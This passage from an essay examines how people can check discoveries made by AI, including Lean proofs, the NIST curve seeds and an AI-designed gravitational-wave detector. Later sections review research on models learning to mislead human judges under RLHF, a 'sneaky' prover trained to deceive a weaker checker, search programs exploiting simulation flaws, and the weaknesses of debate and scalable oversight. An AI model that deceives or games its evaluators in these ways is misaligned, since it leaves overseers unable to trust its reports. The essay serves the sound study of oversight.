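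*2 × (ln n)²*

A 100-digit number requires about 106,000 trials. People can now use the test with a guarantee that it never gives a wrong answer, without knowing how Claude reached the hypothesis. This works only because mathematicians had already worked out what would follow from it. Cohn's worry applies more strongly to results whose consequences nobody has worked out in advance.

There is a good case, then, for getting certainty first. People who study the Riemann proof know that they aren't wasting years on a mistake, and they can test every simplification as they go. Understanding can also follow quickly. According to *Quanta Magazine*'s *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), human experts had unpacked OpenAI's October proof that no zeros have a real part above 7/8 by 19 October. But *Quanta Magazine* contrasted this with other recent AI proofs, and the Riemann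 proof is vastly longer. The rapid shortening is evidence only about code, because Sernau's group didn't need to understand an argument to compress it, as long as the kernel kept accepting the result.

For understanding to follow, somebody also has to want to do the work. Grant Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, suggests that universities give credit for *motivated explanations*, which answer the question of how anyone would think of an idea. A proof can begin with a definition without saying why it is needed, but a motivated explanation may introduce one only after showing the problem it solves (Sanderson, 2026, *If math is more than proof*). It can also start from a natural idea that turns out to be wrong. Black's melting ice would make a good motivated explanation of latent heat, because the puzzle comes before the new concept.

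Sanderson admits that such explanations are not simply right or wrong, and that no program like Lean will ever be able to check them. He thinks people can still judge them reasonably well by asking whether it is clear where each new idea came from. But readers can feel that they understand when they don't, so it would be sensible to look at what they can do afterwards as well. Within days of the unit distance proof, mathematicians used a method from it to refute another conjecture. If number theorists can also use the central inequality of the Riemann proof on other problems, they will have got more from the proof than a correct answer.

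## Discoveries that no program can check

Lean could confirm the Riemann proof because the whole argument can be written as code. Nobody can write the whole argument for a cancer treatment or a tax reform that way, so people need other ways to check what an AI system tells them. Sometimes they can run the answer to see whether it works, have experts read the argument, or test the claim in a laboratory. For the remaining claims, they can only act and wait, perhaps for decades, to see what happens.

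### Running the answer

An American standard for digital signatures, adopted in 2000, uses a small set of elliptic curves, a kind of equation. Each curve comes from a *seed*, a string of 20 bytes. The National Security Agency supplied the seeds without explanation, and some people suspected that it had picked seeds that produced curves it could break. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the best available story was that an agency employee, Jerry Solinas, had made the seeds from a joke sentence along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise".

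In *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds*, Faridi (2026) reports that someone at Anthropic gave the problem to an internal version of Claude without mentioning this story. Claude solved it in under half an hour. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock. For the curve called P-256, the starting number is 871,696,354, the clock value for 01:52:34 on 16 August 1997. The seed is the 1,842nd group of 20 bytes that the generator produces from that number.

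Anyone can repeat this. In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) describes doing so with a short program, three years after offering a reward for the answer. The result is too unlikely to be a coincidence. Trying 10,000 groups for every second of 1997 and 1998 would cover about 6 × 10¹¹ groups, and there are about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ possible seeds, so the chance of hitting a particular seed by luck is about 4 in 10³⁷.

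The answer also puts a limit on how much the agency could have cheated. Valsorda generously supposes that it could choose any second in those two years and any of the first 16 suitable curves:

*choices = 63 million × 16 ≈ 1 billion ≈ 2³⁰*

The method of cheating that people had taken most seriously needed about 2⁷⁰ choices, roughly a trillion times as many.

In Valsorda's list, the procedure accepts 21 seeds, but the published standards contain only 10 of them, and nobody knows why the agency skipped the other 11. Running the procedure can't explain that choice, because it only confirms what the procedure produces. Still, this is about as good as a check can be outside formal proof, and it didn't require anyone to learn a new concept.

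### Reading by experts

OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists came with Lean code but still needed human readers. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and "exists" means it is mathematically well defined. The written version is 1,147 pages long, according to *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026). A committee of five experts, led by the physicist David Gross, examined the proof before releasing it.

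Douglas, Gross and colleagues explain in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026) that a computer determines whether the formal proof is valid. The hard question was whether the theorem it proves is the one OpenAI announced. In a statement of 3 November, Douglas and colleagues said they were comparing the code's definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and the code with the written account.

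The committee found that the formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to establish that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory. Similarly, a theorem meant to be about pi might state only that some number lies between 3 and 4. A program would accept a proof of it, but 3.5 satisfies the statement as well as pi does. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. It also found that the proof didn't properly credit the earlier work it rests on, which Lean doesn't check.

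Expert reading is slow, and experts make mistakes. OpenAI's October release contained 722 papers, and Xena reports that only about 45 per cent came with any Lean code. That leaves about 400 for readers to check, and the release has already lost three of these to a sign error. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes a test in which physicists contributed 50 unpublished problems, each about a day's work for a leading researcher. GPT-6 Astra seemed to solve nearly 90 per cent of them. When the organisers showed it the official solutions to the rest, it argued that those solutions contained the mistakes, and it turned out to have solved 49 of the 50.

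Andreas Karch, who had written one of the faulty solutions, now has the model check one of his old papers for errors each day. An error is usually much easier to recognise than to find, so a physicist can accept a correction without trusting the model. Some proposals for checking harder claims rely on this asymmetry.

### Experiment

A gravitational wave slightly changes the distances between objects as it passes. The LIGO detectors measure this change with laser light sent along two four-kilometre arms. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) used a search program to look for better designs. They gave it a grid of lasers, mirrors and beam splitters with up to 187 adjustable numbers in the smallest version. The program changed these numbers to make a simulated detector more sensitive. After about 1.5 million hours of processor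 time, it found more than 50 designs that outperformed a planned successor to LIGO, even when that detector's settings were tuned for the same task.

The best design for studying what happens after two neutron stars merge was on average 4.1 times as sensitive. Such a detector sees about 4.1 times as far in every direction, so the number of events within reach grows with the cube:

*4.1³ ≈ 69*

The researchers knew these scores long before they knew how the designs worked. Rana Adhikari says in Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* that the first designs "looked like alien things or AI things". Even after simplifying the program's output, the team took months to understand one design, which sent the light round an extra three-kilometre ring. The design seems to have used a way of reducing quantum noise that Russian theorists had worked out decades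 earlier but nobody had tried.

Another design may have given people a newer idea. Light pressing on a movable mirror can act like a spring, and physicists had already used such *optical springs* to strengthen a detector's signal. The program's design for detecting supernovae does this with a different layout and makes the signal about a thousand times stronger, while the noise grows only a little. Krenn and colleagues call it a new generalisation of optical springs, which gives other engineers at least a new defined term they can use.

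But nobody has built any of these detectors, so they have been tested only in simulation. The program was rewarded for a high score in the simulation, and it found some designs that scored well because the simulation differed from the real world. When the researchers calculated sensitivity at too few frequencies, the program found useless designs with very narrow peaks at exactly those frequencies. Some of the simplified designs would also have had far too much noise from heat, which the search had ignored, so the researchers had to optimise them again with longer light paths.

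A separate design from Krenn's group has passed an experimental test. A search program proposed a new way to *entangle* particles that had never met. Entangled particles share a single quantum state, so measurements on them are linked even when they are far apart. Krenn was convinced the proposal was wrong until the group's analysis confirmed it. In December 2024 a team led by Xiao-Song Ma of Nanjing University reported that they had built the experiment and that it worked. At that point, even someone who didn't understand the design at all could have accepted it.

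### Consequences that come late

Steed (2026), in *数学已被 AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？*, mentions a researcher who reports having developed a new proposal for quantum gravity with GPT-6 Astra. Quantum gravity is the missing theory that would unite general relativity with quantum mechanics. Neither a machine nor any feasible experiment can check the proposal.

Advice on policy and strategy is harder still, because people may have to act on it. Suppose a model studies a century of economic records and sorts towns into two kinds that no economist has distinguished. It advises a government to put its investment into towns of the first kind, and predicts that this will raise national growth from 2.0 to 2.2 per cent a year. After 50 years, people would be about 10 per cent richer than otherwise, so the advice matters. But if growth typically varies by 2 percentage points from one year to the next, the effect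 is very hard to see. For it to stand out by two standard errors,

*0.2 = 2 × 2 ÷ √(number of years)*

which gives 400 years. This assumes that growth without the advice would have averaged exactly 2 per cent, which nobody could know.

In ethics, even waiting to see the results may not show whether a new concept is better. If a model proposes a revised concept of harm, whether people think adopting it improved the world will depend partly on which concept they use to judge. They can test the new concept on cases they feel sure about, and reject it if, say, it permits torture for fun. But many slave owners felt sure that slavery was permissible, so a test that rejects every revision contrary to firm opinion would have rejected some of the best ones.

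*Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) describes part of the difficulty. An agent is *cognitively uncontainable* for us if we can't hold all its possible strategies in our minds, or predict sharply what it can and can't do. A strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice within the game, since anyone who could predict its every move could play as well as it does. The novice can still predict that the program won't knock the board over. In noughts and crosses, by contrast, a person who knows the basic strategy can draw against even a perfect player.

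The agent may be no more intelligent than we are and only be searching where people rarely look, as Krenn's program was. Yudkowsky calls the uncontainability *strong* when the agent uses facts we don't know, so that we wouldn't recognise its plan as good even if we saw it. People in the eleventh century could have understood cooling a house with river water, but not a sketch of an air conditioner.

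But they could have felt the cold air if someone had built it, and the chess novice finds out who won within an hour or so. Uncontainability is a much smaller problem when results come quickly and everyone can recognise them. The advice about towns has neither advantage, so the government would have to judge it mainly by how convincing it sounds.

### Learning to convince

A system rewarded for convincing people may learn to convince them whether or not it is right.

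1. Training makes answers more common if the people judging them approve.
2. If the judges can't check an answer, their approval depends on what they can see, such as whether it is clear, confident and close to what they already believe.
3. On some questions, a false answer does better in these respects than the true one.
4. On those questions, training makes the false answer more common.

Suppose half of a model's answers are true but unfamiliar, and judges approve 40 per cent of them. The other half are false but familiar, and judges approve 60 per cent. Under the training rule in *DeepSeek-R1*, the average advantage is (0.4 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = −0.2 for a true answer and +0.2 for a false one. Training therefore pushes the model towards false answers without any intention to deceive on its part, much as the detector search drifted towards narrow peaks.

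Wen, Zhong and colleagues found this effect in an early experiment, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained models on human approval and gave people a few minutes to judge each answer. The models became more convincing but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on questions about a text and 18 on programming problems. These judges had the concepts they needed but little time, so they would presumably have caught many of the errors if given a day. Extra time helps much less when a judge lacks the relevant concept.

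The third step is the one to dispute. A true answer often has an advantage, because a false one has to stay consistent with everything the judges can look up. It loses much of this advantage when it rests on a revised concept. For example, the claim that melting ice absorbs a great deal of heat without getting hotter sounds like a contradiction to someone who has a single concept, "degree of heat", for both heat and temperature.

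### Setting one system against another

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. Each system earns a reward for winning, so it has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The judge only has to recognise an error that one of the systems has pointed out.

The method can, in principle, handle arguments far too long for the judge to read. Suppose a calculation has a million steps. Its defender states the result at the halfway point, and the critic says which half contains a mistake. They repeat this with the chosen half until a single step is left, which takes 20 rounds because 2²⁰ is just over a million. The judge then checks only that step.

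The best-known test of debate with human judges used questions about stories that the debaters had read and the judges had not. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found that judges chose the right one of two answers 88 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 per cent with no help. Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate, so pressure to convince can be useful when there is an opponent. But the judges lacked only information about the stories, and they could understand any passage that a debater quoted to them. A quotation would not be enough to teach them a concept they lacked.

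Supervision works less well when the gap in ability is large. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had weaker models supervise stronger ones in several games. With a gap of 400 Elo points, supervision succeeded about 52 per cent of the time in debate and 10 per cent at catching flaws deliberately hidden in code.

Debate also needs a critic who can find the mistake. In 2020 Barnes and Christiano described the problem of *obfuscated arguments*, long arguments with a flaw that neither side can locate. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, each of which looks 99.9 per cent certain. The chance that all of them hold, if their errors are independent, is

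*0.999^1000 ≈ 37 per cent*

An honest critic can say that the argument is probably wrong somewhere. But whichever step the critic challenges will almost certainly hold up, so the judge will side with the defender. The judge can't reject every long argument either, because some are correct.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a way round this. One system breaks its claim into parts, and the other gives each part a probability instead of having to find the flaw. The first system then has to show that one of these probabilities is wrong. The paper proves that an honest system can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses, provided the conclusion doesn't depend on very small changes in the probabilities.

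That condition excludes the example above. If each step were 99.99 per cent certain instead of 99.9, the whole argument would be about 90 per cent certain instead of 37, and no judge can reliably tell 99.9 per cent confidence in a step from 99.99. The method suits claims with several separate lines of support better than those that rest on one long chain of reasoning. Advice about towns could have such support, for example from different countries and centuries, but a proposal for quantum gravity may not.

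### Training a system to be easy to check

A developer can also reward a model for writing solutions that a weaker checker can follow. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this on school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They trained a small model to tell right solutions from wrong ones. They then rewarded a larger model for correct solutions that the small model accepted and, when it was assigned a "sneaky" role, for wrong solutions that the small model accepted. They trained the small model on both kinds of solution and repeated the cycle.

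As training went on, people with little time became better at judging the helpful solutions, although only the small model had judged solutions during training. But they became worse at judging the sneaky ones, so the same process also produces a skilled deceiver, which the developer has to keep in its assigned role. A model rewarded only for right answers solved more of the problems, though its solutions were harder to follow. DeepSeek saw a smaller loss of accuracy when it rewarded its model for reasoning in one language.

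One way to avoid this drawback is to let a model solve the problem by any method and then write an explanation. Anthropic's shortened Riemann proof from 2026, which has a separate edition for human readers, is an example. In mathematics, Lean can check that each rewritten version still proves the theorem. No program could do the same for advice about towns, so the explanation could leave out the real reasons, which brings back the problem of eliciting a system's knowledge.

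Kirchner's group also knew the correct answers to its problems. Training of this sort needs cases in which someone knows which solutions are right, and no such cases exist for claims that nobody can check. Developers have to hope that a habit of clear, honest explanation learned in mathematics will carry over to politics.

### What to do with an unchecked claim

Before deciding whether to follow the advice about towns, a government can check what else the new distinction predicts. If the two kinds of town really differ, they should probably also differ in ways that nobody has told the model about, such as how quickly they recovered from the last recession. An official could look that up within a week. A concept that keeps making correct predictions of this sort deserves some trust, even if the official can't yet say what unites the towns.

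The government can also start with a trial. Suppose it thinks the advice has a 30 per cent chance of being right, and that following it nationwide would gain 10 billion if it is right and lose 8 billion if it is wrong:

*follow it everywhere: 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 8 = −2.6 billion*

*try it first for 0.2 billion, then follow it only if it works: 0.3 × 10 − 0.2 = +2.8 billion*

So a plan can be well worth trying even when it isn't worth adopting. The calculation assumes that the trial gives a clear answer in time and that the government can stop the plan. A plan that can't be reversed or tried on a small scale needs much better evidence in advance.

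A model's good record on other questions is limited evidence that its discovery is correct. If a model is right about mathematics 99 per cent of the time, that may be because a program checked its answers during training, while people's approval shaped its advice about investment. Agreement between several models isn't conclusive either, since they learned from much the same text and tend to resemble one another more than they resemble people.

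People can work with a claim before they know whether it is true, as long as they keep track of what depends on it. When the Yang–Mills committee released the rest of OpenAI's material on 25 November, it marked every item as unassessed and listed the problems it knew of. Mathematicians had long kept track of which theorems assumed the Riemann hypothesis, so they would have known exactly which results to give up if someone had found a zero off the critical line.
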